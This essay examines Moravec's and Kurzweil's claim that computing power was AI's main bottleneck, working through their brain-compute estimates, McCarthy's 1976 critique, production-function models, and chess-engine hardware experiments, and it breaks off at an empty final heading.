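# The hardware-bottleneck thesis of Moravec and Kurzweil after deep learning

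## What Moravec and Kurzweil claimed, and who disagreed

The hardware-bottleneck thesis is the claim that the main obstacle to artificial intelligence was a lack of computing power, and that the software would follow once computing power was cheap. Its best-known advocates are Hans Moravec, a roboticist who worked at Stanford in the 1970s and later at Carnegie Mellon University, and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor of speech and text recognition systems who has written about the future of computing for more than thirty years. Both argued for it before the rise of deep learning, the family of methods behind today's best-known AI systems. Deep learning uses far more computing power than any AI laboratory of the 1990s could have bought, and some people have concluded from its success that Moravec and Kurzweil were right.

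Compute is the amount of calculation a system uses. Moravec measured the speed of computers in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, where an instruction is one elementary step such as adding two numbers. Researchers now usually count floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. FLOP measures the quantity of calculation rather than its speed, so a slow machine can perform any number of FLOP if it runs long enough. A neural network is a program made of many simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Training adjusts those strengths, over many examples, until the network's answers improve. Running the network afterwards doesn't change the strengths, and a single use takes a tiny fraction of the compute that training took.

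In *Reflections on 2025*, Samuel Albanie (2025) calls the thesis the "Compute Theory of Everything". Albanie, who worked on computer vision at Oxford before moving to the evaluation of AI systems, describes how he came to accept it. He had spent months designing specialised vision networks when, in early 2021, a simple system beat them because its makers had put vastly more compute into pretraining, the first, general stage of training. He then found that Moravec's essays had already set out the idea. Moravec wrote that AI tends to improve at the pace at which researchers get faster hardware, and Albanie counts that line among the most consequential in the literature. He expects no plateau because much bigger computing clusters are coming.

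This is decent evidence that scale beat hand-crafted methods in one field in 2021, but weaker evidence for Moravec's claim about what had held AI back in earlier decades. A method that wins once it gets more compute might still have been out of reach in 1976 or 1998 for reasons other than hardware.

Kurzweil claims to have been vindicated. In his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he writes, "We have kept on schedule," and reports that a dollar then bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, after inflation. Yet when he explains how AI came to master Go and pass bar exams, he credits algorithmic innovations and the emergence of big data, though he thinks cheap computing underlies both. Naming these three causes does not show that computing power was the bottleneck.

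### Moravec in 1976

In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, Moravec (1976) inferred from animal evolution that intelligence need not be as hard to build as people assumed. Octopuses and birds evolved clever behaviour separately from mammals, and in birds it depends on forebrain regions that mammals lack. He held that the near-human animals have large nervous systems in common, with about a hundred billion neurons, compared with a million for a bee.

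Moravec estimated that the PDP-10, a Digital Equipment Corporation mainframe and the usual machine in AI laboratories, was 1.6 million times too slow to match human vision. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated what the eye sends to the brain as a million-pixel image, refreshed ten times a second. He reckoned that the visual cortex is a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that carries out one simple operation, such as picking out edges, and that it therefore performs about a thousand such operations on every image, or 10,000 a second. A PDP-10 with carefully hand-written code needed about 160 seconds for a single whole-image operation, so it would have needed about 1.6 million seconds to do what the visual cortex does in one second.

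Moravec then reduced his estimate by roughly a factor of ten, because a programmable computer can skip operations that a given part of a picture does not need. This left human vision equivalent to 100,000 PDP-10s. He separately estimated that the whole brain handles 40 trillion bits a second, about a million times the PDP-10's maximum, by assuming that 40 billion neurons can each switch on or off a thousand times a second. He admitted that these assumptions were open to attack. He also pointed out that no researcher had the PDP-10's full speed available. Sharing the machine with other users, and programming it in a convenient language instead of machine code, could cut the computing power available to one person by a further factor of a thousand.

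Moravec made the causal argument by analogy with flight. Birds and bats proved that heavier-than-air flight was possible, but people who tried it without enough engine power found it heartbreakingly hard, while with enough power even a roof shingle will fly. Aerodynamic refinement came most easily to people who already had bad aeroplanes to learn from. Albanie retells this as a story about ornithopters, machines with flapping wings, whose builders were pursuing the wrong design. Moravec's own examples were Samuel Langley's steam-powered aircraft and attempts at human-powered flight, which were short of power. The difference matters because if the AI programs of the 1970s were like ornithopters, more computing power would not have made them work without a better design.

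Moravec thought the basic methods for AI were mostly known already. He wrote that there were "known brute force solutions to most AI problems", which were impractical only because computers were too weak. In his view, researchers were spending their careers looking for methods that needed less computing power, with no evidence that such methods existed. He also argued, more carefully, that faster computers would help research itself. People could try out rival schemes and compare the results, which would suggest improvements. Better compilers would take over some of the programming, and algebra systems would speed up the theory. The early products would be clumsy but would help to build their successors.

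In the essay, Moravec claimed both that the necessary programs already existed in outline and that faster machines would help people find programs they did not yet have. A list of the existing programs would be evidence for the first claim, but Moravec gave none. The second claim needs little evidence beyond the ordinary observation that people who can run more experiments learn faster.

Moravec thought his colleagues had failed to notice that their machines were inadequate because of wishful thinking, fear that saying so would frighten off funders, and a snobbish desire for AI to be like theoretical physics, with laws to discover before anyone built anything. He also noted that computers had improved tenfold every five years since the field's early days, yet the results had been "embarrassingly sparse". He took this to mean that the machines were still much too small, though a sceptic could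 as easily conclude that the field's main problem was not a lack of computing power.

### McCarthy's comments

Moravec thanked John McCarthy, who had given artificial intelligence its name and ran the laboratory at Stanford. McCarthy replied within weeks. McCarthy (1976), in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, doubted the main conclusion. He saw no guarantee that the field's current ideas would yield human-level intelligence, or human-level vision, even with a billion times the existing processing power, which was a thousand times more than Moravec was asking for. He thought that existing computers could reach human-level intelligence, and perhaps human-level vision, if somebody programmed them well enough. He still granted that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's million-fold increase. These views are consistent, because extra power can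 make AI easier to achieve even if it is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary.

McCarthy shared Moravec's general optimism but called the sentence about known brute-force solutions "simply false". He argued from Moravec's own numbers. Fully processing one million-pixel picture on the PDP-10 would take a thousand operations at 160 seconds each, or 160,000 seconds (about 44 hours). The newer KL-10 would take 32,000 seconds, or about nine hours. Moravec had already used several times 44 hours of computer time, so if he knew a brute-force solution to vision, he could demonstrate it on a single picture by letting the program run.

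This seems right, as far as it goes. A slow computer gives the same answer as a fast one, only later, so anyone who has the program can demonstrate it on a slow machine. The PDP-10's memory held about 9.4 million bits, roughly nine for every pixel of such a picture, with nothing left over for the program, but a smaller picture would have made the point nearly as well.

McCarthy's argument doesn't refute the claim about search. At 44 hours a picture, comparing a hundred versions of a vision program on a thousand pictures each would take about five hundred years. Training a neural network is an extreme case of the same problem, since it consists of a huge number of small adjustments, each of which starts from the result of the last. One long run can prove that a known program works, but it does very little for somebody who is still looking for the program, as everybody was in 1976.

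McCarthy's own positive belief has fared no better than Moravec's brute-force solutions. Nobody has produced a program with human-level vision that runs on a PDP-10. Such a program may still be possible, and few people have had a reason to try writing one since faster machines became available.

In 2000 Moravec conceded more than he had before. He allowed that some highly abstract program for humanlike reasoning might run on existing computers, as the traditionalists hoped, though devising it might take geniuses whole lifetimes or be beyond human ability altogether. But he thought it absurd to suppose that the computers of the day were big enough for sensing. Eyes and ears deliver megabytes of raw data every second, and programs that see or hear weigh thousands or millions of hypotheses to interpret mere snippets of it.

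The disagreement reflects a trade-off that Moravec had already described in 1976. Programs that are quick to write tend to run slowly, while efficient programs take longer to design, so computing power can substitute for ingenuity. On that view, he and McCarthy differed less about what was possible than about whether computing power or ingenuity would be cheaper, and the falling price of computing favored Moravec's position.

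### The retina estimate

Two decades after the first essay, Moravec based the estimate on stronger evidence in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). This time he started from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understood it unusually well, and robot-vision researchers had written programs that did a similar job, so he could compare a piece of nervous tissue with working software.

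A million fibres leave the retina, and each one reports whether there is an edge or a movement in its own small patch of the image. The retina handles about ten images a second. Vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement. Hence:

1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images a second = 1,000 million instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.

The human brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Hence:

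1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS.

The multiplication by size is the weak step. Moravec scaled up by volume, but his own paper gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of only a thousand. Scaling by neurons would have given 1 million MIPS, a hundredth of his figure, though both measures are reasonable. That lower number is close to his 1976 estimate, which equated the brain to a million PDP-10s, each delivering just under 1 MIPS. Moravec cited the chess computer Deep Blue as support, rating its special chips at 3 million MIPS, but to make the figures agree he had to suppose that Garry Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one-thirtieth.

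Another assumption, that efficient software already exists, matters more for the thesis. Moravec said his figure was probably too low for simulating actual neurons. It applied to very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. People had such programs for the retina, but nothing like them for most of the rest of the brain. The estimate is therefore of how fast a computer must be to run such software, and by itself gives no reason to expect that anyone will write it.

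### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

The power of computers in general grew a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990. Moravec argued that the power available to a typical AI program stayed near 1 MIPS over the same period, which by his conversion is about the level of an insect.

Computing power per AI researcher stayed flat until 1990 because each researcher had less and less money to spend on machines. *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998), a summary of a chapter from his book of that year, gives the prices. In the mid-1960s, when American defence funding was plentiful after Sputnik, AI researchers used machines that cost $10 million. The price fell to $1 million in the 1970s, $100,000 in the early 1980s and $10,000 by the end of that decade. Computers of the same speed kept getting cheaper, and a growing number of researchers with modest grants bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones.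 By 1990 a low-end personal computer supplied 1 MIPS for $1,000, and researchers had no cheaper machines to move to. Power per researcher then rose, reaching several hundred MIPS by 1998.

In those years programs began to read printed text, transcribe speech and steer vehicles across country. In 1996 the theorem-proving program EQP settled a conjecture in algebra by Herbert Robbins that mathematicians had been unable to resolve for sixty years. It ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer. At 1 MIPS the same run would have taken almost five years, and a 1970s laboratory is unlikely to have given up its PDP-10 for that long.

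This is a much better argument than anything in the 1976 essay. It explains why AI did not improve while computers did: the gains in computing power never reached AI programs. Chess provides a comparison group, since it attracted sponsors with big machines throughout the period and its programs kept improving.

But the argument rests on a correlation in time, and methods and data changed along with the machines in the 1990s, so a chart of MIPS against achievements cannot separate their effects. Moravec describes some of these changes himself. At the end of the 1980s, programs that read printed text ran on machines of about 10 MIPS and used hand-built detectors for the parts of letters. Programs that could learn unusual typefaces from examples appeared once machines passed 100 MIPS, and the best of the later ones learned everything from examples. Sphinx II, a speech recogniser that Raj Reddy's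 group at Carnegie Mellon demonstrated in 1992, learned from hundreds of hours of recorded speech.

Moravec argued that greater computing power had made new methods possible. The best results at 1 MIPS came from carefully hand-crafted programs, but by 100 MIPS a program could have so many adjustable settings that learning procedures set them better than overburdened programmers did. This is the most plausible account in his work of how software might follow hardware, and it does not require that anybody knew the solutions in 1976.

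He also acknowledged that the freeze was partly voluntary. Researchers stayed at 1 MIPS mainly from necessity, he wrote, but also from habit and a lingering opinion that the early machines should have been powerful enough. People who agreed with McCarthy had no strong reason to pool their grants and buy one big computer.

### Kurzweil on where the software would come from

Kurzweil, who is famous for his charts of falling computer prices, repeatedly denied that hardware was enough for human-level intelligence. In the postscript to his early book *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, he expected machines of brain-like complexity early in the twenty-first century but added that human-level intelligence would "not automatically follow". In a 1992 magazine column, *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, he called a system's architecture and organisation at least as important as its capacity.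 In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he described brain-scale hardware as "a necessary but not sufficient condition" and the software as "even more salient".

Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power by counting its connections. He assumed 100 billion neurons, 1,000 connections per neuron, and 200 calculations a second per connection, for a total of 20 million billion calculations a second, two hundred times Moravec's figure. He considered his estimate conservatively high, but this mattered little to him because on an exponential curve a large error in the target shifts the date by only a few years.

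The public argument also shifted from hardware to software. In *The Ascendance of Science and Technology*, Kurzweil (2002) recalled that when his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* appeared three years earlier, people disputed whether the hardware would ever come. He said that far fewer did by 2002, and that the remaining doubt was about software. In a 2005 Forbes article, excerpted in the Kurzweil Library's *Long Live AI* (2005), he said that the controversy had come to focus on the algorithms.

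He believed some of those algorithms were already finished. In 1992 he wrote that in speech recognition, among other areas, they needed only more powerful computers. This is the hardware-bottleneck thesis in its purest form, though he applied it only to particular tasks. He proposed to achieve intelligence as a whole by copying the brain. Researchers could learn how each region is wired by freezing a brain and scanning it slice by slice, or by scanning living brains with ever finer instruments. Engineers would then design artificial networks that work on the same principles. Kurzweil (2001), in *One Half of an Argument*, cited as an example Lloyd Watts's software models of more than a dozen brain regions that handle sound, and said that a speech recogniser with those models at its front end could pick out one speaker against background noise. Kurzweil expected detailed models of all the brain's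 several hundred regions within thirty years.

Kurzweil argued that the job was manageable. He estimated that the human genome, without its repetition, holds about 23 million bytes of useful information. The wiring of an adult brain holds vastly more than the whole genome, so the genome cannot list the connections. It must instead specify a fairly simple process that starts out partly random and organises itself through experience. The description of that process would therefore be short, though it could still be very hard to find.

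This forecast of where the software would come from was mostly wrong. GPT-4 and Gemini, which Kurzweil celebrates in his 2024 book, were not built from brain scans. Their designers took from neuroscience the general idea of a network of simple units, which is far older than any of these essays, and worked out most of the rest by experiment. But Kurzweil never said that copying the brain was the only route. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* he also imagined training large neural networks, in combination with other techniques, to read.

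### Lanier and Bostrom

In 2000 the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, attacked this outlook in an essay titled *One Half a Manifesto*. By Kurzweil's account, Lanier granted for the sake of argument that processor speed, memory and bandwidth were growing exponentially, but saw no such growth in quality. He called software "brittle" and "unwieldy", and thought it nearly impossible to get a computer to do something complicated reliably and in a way that people could later modify. He thought Kurzweil and his allies were counting on a deus ex machina to deliver the programs.

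Kurzweil answered that software was improving too. In 1985, $5,000 bought a speech recogniser with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, and in 2001, $50 bought a better one with 100,000. This is weaker evidence than he wanted, because the later program ran on a far faster computer. He also estimated, from forty years of writing software, that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, while the price-performance of processors doubled every year. If those rates are right, they support Lanier's argument. Over thirty years, hardware would improve about a billionfold and programmers' productivity about thirtyfold, so if people had to write the software of intelligence by hand, it would fall further behind the hardware every year.

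Kurzweil's better reply was that engineers would not write the software by hand. In pattern recognition, his own speciality, they used neural networks and other methods that organise themselves around data. Such systems can grow complex without the brittleness of explicit rules, and can behave in ways their designers did not predict. He added that this was not an easy short cut. The argument has held up better than anything else he wrote about software in these years, and it agrees with what Moravec had noticed about programs running at more than 100 MIPS.

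In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) took Moravec's estimate of 100 trillion operations a second as the lower bound for a human-level machine. He calculated an upper bound a thousand times higher by counting signals at every synapse. He argued that the machine would also need adequate learning rules, a suitable initial structure for the network, and a rich flow of sensory input. Cameras and microphones could provide the input. For the structure, he relied on evidence that the cortex is flexible. When experimenters rerouted visual signals into the hearing region of newborn ferrets' brains, that region became sensitive to visual features. If one patch of cortex can learn another's function, neuroscientists may not need to uncover a separate design for every ability. He estimated that they would find the basic principles in about fifteen years, but called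 this a wild guess.

Bostrom was as firm as Moravec that AI could not have succeeded in the 1970s, because the hardware was not powerful enough. He wrote that since this limit was disappearing, the old failures had little bearing on the future. That inference is too quick, because if machines with the computing power of an insect were bound to fail, their failure is no evidence of whether the ideas were good or would have worked on better machines.

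One of his technical judgements shows how hard it was to know. He thought backpropagation, the standard procedure for training neural networks, worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but did not scale well. Engineers now use it to train the largest networks in the world. This is a strong example for Moravec's argument, because the method already existed in 1998, a well-informed optimist dismissed it, and it turned out to benefit from enormous amounts of compute. However, engineers also changed a good deal around the procedure before it worked at that size.

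In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer had reached 260 trillion operations a second, well past Moravec's figure for the brain, and that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. This should have troubled anyone who believed that brain-scale hardware would bring the software with it. Moravec had already offered an explanation in 1998, when he predicted that the first machines of that size would be used for physical simulations. He argued that nobody would use a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to imitate one human being when human beings were so plentiful, and that AI researchers would have to wait until they could afford the same computing power themselves.

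## Three meanings of a hardware bottleneck, and how to test them

In 2005 Blue Gene/L exceeded Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing speed, and no human-level AI followed. Whether that counts against the hardware-bottleneck thesis depends on what "bottleneck" means. People have used the word for three claims, which need different evidence.

The necessary reading is that nobody could have achieved the result without the larger hardware, even with the later methods and data. For example, a neural network with a billion adjustable strengths would not have fitted in the PDP-10's memory, however well people understood training, because the memory had room for less than a hundredth of a bit per strength.

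On the sufficient reading, methods people already knew would have produced the result once larger hardware was available. Breaking a cipher by trying every key works this way. The program is easy to write, but it might run for a thousand years on a slow computer. On a computer a million times faster, it would finish in about nine hours.

Under the binding reading, hardware is the bottleneck at a particular time if more hardware would have produced more progress than a comparable effort on methods or data. Suppose a speech laboratory can afford either another programmer or a computer that halves the length of every training run. If the computer would lower the error rate more than the programmer would, compute is the binding input for that laboratory in that year, though it may not be a few years later.

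A case can support one of these readings and refute another. More hardware is sufficient to break the cipher but may not be necessary, since a mathematician who found a weakness in the cipher could break it on the slow computer. The billion-strength network needs the hardware, but the hardware is not sufficient, because someone must also know how to train the network. McCarthy rejected both necessity and sufficiency in 1976 but came close to accepting the binding reading. Moravec asserted sufficiency in his remark about known brute-force solutions, but his argument from thirty years at 1 MIPS mostly supports the binding reading. Kurzweil accepted necessity and explicitly rejected sufficiency.

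### Compute, methods and data as inputs

A formula makes the differences easier to see. Let performance depend on compute (C), methods (M) and data (D), and score each input by the performance it would allow if the other two were unlimited. If the inputs cannot replace one another at all, performance is the smallest of the three scores:

performance = min(C, M, D)

Economists often use a gentler formula, the Cobb-Douglas function, which multiplies the inputs after raising each to a fixed power. With equal powers it is:

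performance = C^(1/3) × M^(1/3) × D^(1/3)

Here is what happens to each when methods stay at 5, data stays at 8 and compute grows.

| Compute | Minimum function | Cobb-Douglas function |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 4 | 5.4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5.8 |
| 8 | 5 | 6.8 |
| 16 | 5 | 8.6 |

Under the minimum function, only compute limits performance until it reaches 5. Methods then become the bottleneck, and more compute adds nothing. Doubling the methods score to 10 when compute is at 16 raises performance to 8, where data becomes the limit. A researcher whose whole career fell between the first two rows would have seen every gain come from hardware, and could easily have expected that to continue.

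Under the Cobb-Douglas function, doubling any one of compute, methods or data raises performance by 26%, so no single input is the bottleneck. Strict necessity also fails, at least in theory, because methods eight times better would make up for a computer eight times slower.

*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) fits a Cobb-Douglas function to five decades of AI research output, with exponents of 0.2 on compute and 0.8 on labour. Doubling labour therefore raises output by 74%, compared with 15% for doubling compute. Yet the paper presents the model as a way to quantify the idea that Moore's law, the long exponential improvement in computer chips, has been the main driver of progress. Compute can still have been the main driver because it grew so much. If it doubled every two years for fifty years, it would multiply output by 32, and labour would have to grow 76-fold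 to have the same effect.

So an input can account for most past growth without being the best one to buy more of. With these exponents, an extra dollar spent on compute yields more research output than one spent on labour only when compute takes up less than a fifth of the budget. AI researchers who bought ever cheaper machines before 1990 may well have been spending less than that share on compute. But the fit concerns labour, which takes time to produce methods, so it is at best indirect evidence about the three inputs above.

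Most real cases probably lie between the two formulas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that whether an input can become a bottleneck depends on how complementary the inputs are, meaning how much each needs the others to be useful. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a more general function that includes the minimum and Cobb-Douglas functions as special cases. One parameter sets how easily compute and research labour can replace each other.

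That paper also considers why compute might stay scarce while it grows. It counts the experiments a laboratory can run near the size of the leading models by dividing the laboratory's research compute by the compute needed to train one leading model. The count goes up if smaller runs are informative. For example, a laboratory with enough research compute for ten full-size runs can do 10,000 experiments if it can learn as much from runs a thousandth of the size. If its research compute and the compute needed to train a leading model both grow tenfold, it can still do only 10,000.

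### The claim that hardware brings software in time

Besides sufficiency, Moravec made the weaker claim that faster computers help people find the methods they lack. If so, methods are no longer a separate input in the formula, because their growth depends on earlier compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* models this by making the rate at which algorithms improve depend on the number of experiments and the people who run them.

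The claim that faster hardware eventually leads to the necessary software is more plausible than the claim that hardware is sufficient, but it is much harder to refute. Sufficiency implies that known methods will work as soon as somebody runs them on the new computer, whereas a defender of the weaker claim can answer every failure by asking for another ten years. Nearly any invention will also seem to confirm the weaker claim, since its inventors had faster computers than their predecessors did. To make it testable, its defenders must say in advance how long the software will take to follow the hardware, or show that a particular discovery depended on experiments that older computers could not have run.

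This problem was central to an online argument in December 2021. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who has written about the risks of advanced AI since the 1990s, imagined conversations between himself and a series of forecasters, starting with Moravec. He wrote that Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* forecast human-level AI around 2010, when supercomputers would reach 10 trillion operations a second, Moravec's 1988 estimate for the brain. Yudkowsky granted that the hardware forecast was nearly right and said a machine of that speed arrived in 2008. That date is too late, since Blue Gene/L was already more than twenty times that fast in 2005.

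He objected to the step from hardware to AI because Moravec had graphed only the available compute. The date of AI also depends on what people know about building minds and on how much compute a mind requires at each level of knowledge. Available compute rises, the requirement falls as people learn more, and AI becomes possible when the two meet.

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, replied in the comments under Yudkowsky's essay that Moravec had said only that human-level compute would become cheap in the 2020s. On this account, cheap compute was a prerequisite, "seeds take time to sprout", and Moravec had not committed himself to how long the software would then take. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, called Yudkowsky's version uncharitable. He quoted a sentence in which Moravec expected $10 million supercomputers to reach the necessary speed before 2010 and $1,000 home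 machines to reach it by 2030, and he took the implied forecast for AI to be "between 2010 and 2030" with wide error bars. Daniel Kokotajlo skimmed *Mind Children* and found predictions of human-equivalent power on a personal computer in forty years and of machines that surpass people in every important way within fifty. Yudkowsky answered that Moravec might have revised his argument between 1988 and 1998.

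They were grading different claims. Moravec predicted the arrival of the hardware well. If he also forecast human-level AI for 2010, he was wrong about that. In 2021, the deadline in Christiano's version was still nine years away. Gwern's version has no deadline, so Moravec cannot be called wrong under it, but he cannot get credit for being right either. Even a correct date would not show that the hardware caused AI to arrive, since AI could arrive on schedule for reasons that had little to do with hardware.

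Something similar happened to Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy forecast AI from trends in compute. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a later reappraisal, praises Cotra for expecting scaling to work but rejects the report's central date, in the 2050s, as no longer plausible.

Other commenters argued about the causal claim itself. Carl Shulman wrote that compute had grown by many orders of magnitude and human labour on AI by only a few, so forecasters should give compute most of their attention. Vanessa Kosoy objected that holding labour constant does not hold algorithms constant. She was right, because a research community that never grows can still find new methods every year. Mark Xu suggested that every algorithm has a range of compute within which more compute helps a lot, and that new algorithms matter largely because they extend the range. Kosoy pointed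 out that his model assumes people find a good algorithm fairly soon after the compute for it is available. This makes his model a version of the claim that hardware brings software in time, but with a short delay. A long wait between affordable hardware and a working method would count against it.

### Swapping methods and machines

A swap comparison separates the two causes by running new methods on old machines, or old methods on new ones.

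| | Old machines | New machines |
|---|---|---|
| **Old methods** | The starting point | Tests the sufficient reading: success means that hardware was enough |
| **New methods** | Tests the necessary reading: success means that the larger hardware was not needed | The result to explain |

One can test the binding reading by comparing how much each swap improves on the starting point. The test is only rough, because the reading concerns what comparable effort would have achieved, and the table doesn't show how much effort the faster machines and better methods took.

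*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (2020) reports an actual experiment of this kind. A SAT solver is a program that searches for true or false values for the variables in a logical formula that make the whole formula true. The experiment compared modern solvers on twenty-year-old hardware with twenty-year-old solvers on modern hardware. Progress in algorithms had at least as much impact as progress in hardware. This is good evidence against treating hardware as the main cause of progress in that field, though the two causes are not fully separate even there, because programmers write solvers to exploit features of newer chips.

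SAT solvers of this kind don't need large training sets, but most modern AI systems do, so the comparison has to include data as a third factor. With old and new versions of all three, the table grows from four cells to eight. To test whether new hardware was enough, we then run the old method on a new machine twice, first with data from the method's own time and then with data collected later. If the first run succeeds, hardware was enough. If only the second succeeds, hardware and data were enough together, and the hardware-bottleneck thesis explains only part of the success.

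Compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a better method cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance. If an old method needs 10^20 FLOP and a new one needs 10^19, the gain is 10. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, which led the field before 2017. An LSTM needed 7.9 × 10^15 FLOP to match the performance a transformer reached with 10^15 FLOP, so the gain was 7.9. The gain was larger at a higher level of performance, which makes it scale-dependent.

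Suppose machines have become 1,000 times faster and better methods have added a constant 50-fold gain. Old methods on new machines would then fall short of today's result by a factor of 50, and new methods on old machines by a factor of 1,000. Neither combination matches today's result, so the hardware was necessary but not sufficient. But an old machine could reach that result with the new methods if it ran 1,000 times as long, so a one-day job would take less than three years. A test of necessity therefore means little without a limit on time and money.

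The gain has no finite value if the old method stops improving before it reaches the new one's performance, because no amount of compute will then close the gap. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky makes this kind of objection to Cotra's report, which assumed that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a fixed task every two to three years. Applied backwards, the assumption seemed to him to imply that the methods of 2006 could play professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo, the Go program of 2016, and that language-model methods from before the transformer could match GPT-2, OpenAI's model of 2019, with about twice its compute. He clearly believed neither. His examples count more against applying the average rate of improvement to every task than against the average itself, which can be accurate over many tasks and still be badly wrong about these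 two.

### A trillion times more compute

People can only imagine the swap for AI that nobody has built yet. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, supposed that every computer became a trillion times faster in 2016, with memory and bandwidth to match. Projects that actually used 10^23 FLOP could then have used 10^35. He asked whether the ideas of 2020 would be enough, on such machines, to build AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

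He described five projects:

- a game-playing network the size of a human brain, trained on some 30,000 video games and on predicting text and video
- a language model with 10^17 adjustable strengths, which people would organise into large bureaucracies of copies that divide up tasks and check one another's work
- simulated evolution in a planet-sized virtual world
- automated engineering, which would try out thousands of designs in very detailed simulations
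- a rough simulation of a scanned brain, which a search procedure would adjust until it behaved intelligently

Kokotajlo put the chance of success by the end of 2020 at 90%, and said it would be 99% if he ignored other people's disagreement. He read Cotra's report as implying about 50%.

This is a nearly pure form of the sufficient reading, and it shows two difficulties clearly. With no limit on compute, sufficiency is almost trivial, since a blind search through possible designs would eventually find one that works. *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* deals with this by fixing the limit at 10^35 FLOP. Kokotajlo cites Cotra's estimate that a full rerun of evolution would take about 10^41 FLOP, so to fit within the limit, his virtual world would have to be a million times more efficient than nature.

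The phrase "existing methods" is also loose. Kokotajlo gives his engineers five years with the new machines, and they would surely invent new methods, so part of his 90% reflects the claim that hardware eventually leads to software. He also assumes that the world's video, audio and text could supply the 10^17 pieces of training data for his language model. McCarthy's doubts about a billionfold increase don't contradict Kokotajlo, because researchers in 2020 had many ideas that nobody knew in 1976.

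## Chess and Go

Chess was Moravec's best example. In 1998 he plotted the ratings of chess programs from 1956, when they played like very weak beginners, to 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Moravec credited the improvement to "a handful of good ideas", stored openings and endgames, better scoring of positions, and "especially a ten-million-fold increase" in the number of move sequences a machine could explore. The computer scientist Richard Sutton later used chess and Go to make a similar argument. Old chess programs still run, and chess has a common scale of playing strength, so it is one of the few areas of AI where people can test how much of the improvement came from exploring more move sequences.

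### Looking ahead and judging positions

A chess program searches a branching tree of its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own replies to those, and so on. It uses a rule called an evaluation function to score the positions where it stops searching. A simple one counts the pieces each side has left. The program then chooses the move that leads to the best position it can force.

The tree grows very quickly. If each player always had ten moves available, looking four moves ahead (two by each side) would mean scoring 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead would mean a million. A faster computer can search deeper, but each extra level takes several times as much computation as the one before. A better program can search deeper on the same computer by skipping branches that are unlikely to matter.

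Deep Blue relied mostly on speed. It examined 200 million positions a second and looked fourteen moves ahead on average, counting each side's moves separately. Chess programs on ordinary computers needed about 16,000 instructions per position, and Moravec multiplied the two numbers to get his figure of 3 million MIPS. Deep Blue had this power only for chess, because its general-purpose processors supplied about 1,000 MIPS and the rest came from hundreds of specialized chess chips (Moravec counted 256, other accounts give 480). The 3 million MIPS is therefore what an ordinary computer would have needed to run ordinary 1990s chess software at Deep Blue's speed, and better software might need far less.

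### Modern software on a 1994 computer

*Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020) tested how little computing power a chess program needs to match Kasparov. Hippke took Stockfish 8, a leading free chess program from 2016, and reduced the number of positions it could examine until it played no better than Kasparov. Chess players measure strength in Elo points, and a player with a 200-point advantage should score about 76% against the weaker player. Stockfish 8 played at about 3,400 on a 2019 computer and fell to Kasparov's level of 2,850 at 68 MIPS, slightly below the 70 MIPS of the 486-DX4, a desktop processor released in 1994.

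With the right program, an ordinary PC could have played as well as Kasparov three years before Deep Blue did. Moravec's 3 million MIPS is about 44,000 times what Stockfish needed. Some of that ratio reflects the simplicity of Deep Blue's software. Hippke estimated the gain from better software, relative to the best PC programs of earlier years, at a factor of 100 to 1,000, or a little over ten years of hardware progress. The gain was smaller on the slowest machines, where no program can do much.

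Hippke simulated the slower machines instead of running Stockfish on a real 486, and gave them modern amounts of memory, which may overstate how well the old computer would play. Hippke estimated the error in the speed figures at less than 50%, which hardly matters compared with a factor of 100.

A more serious problem is that people used fast computers to develop Stockfish, so even though the finished program would have run on a 1994 PC, it doesn't follow that anyone could have written it then. Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, noted that some of the knowledge in modern chess programs came from large machines that played or studied huge numbers of games and solved endgames by brute force. Stockfish's developers test new versions against old ones, and many improvements are tiny. A version that is five points stronger should score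 50.7%, and it takes roughly ten thousand games to distinguish that from luck. At four hours a game, a single 1994 PC would have needed more than four years to test one such change. Programmers could have used much quicker games, but they would still have tested far fewer ideas than Stockfish's developers did.

Neural networks make the gap between the compute needed to run a program and the compute needed to develop it even larger. Hippke found that Leela Chess Zero, which uses a neural network to judge positions, could play at a rating of about 3,000 on a 200-MHz Pentium, a desktop processor of the 1990s. Stockfish 8 reached the same level with half as much compute. But Leela's network learned from millions of games against itself, which nobody could have produced on a Pentium.

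### Old software on modern computers

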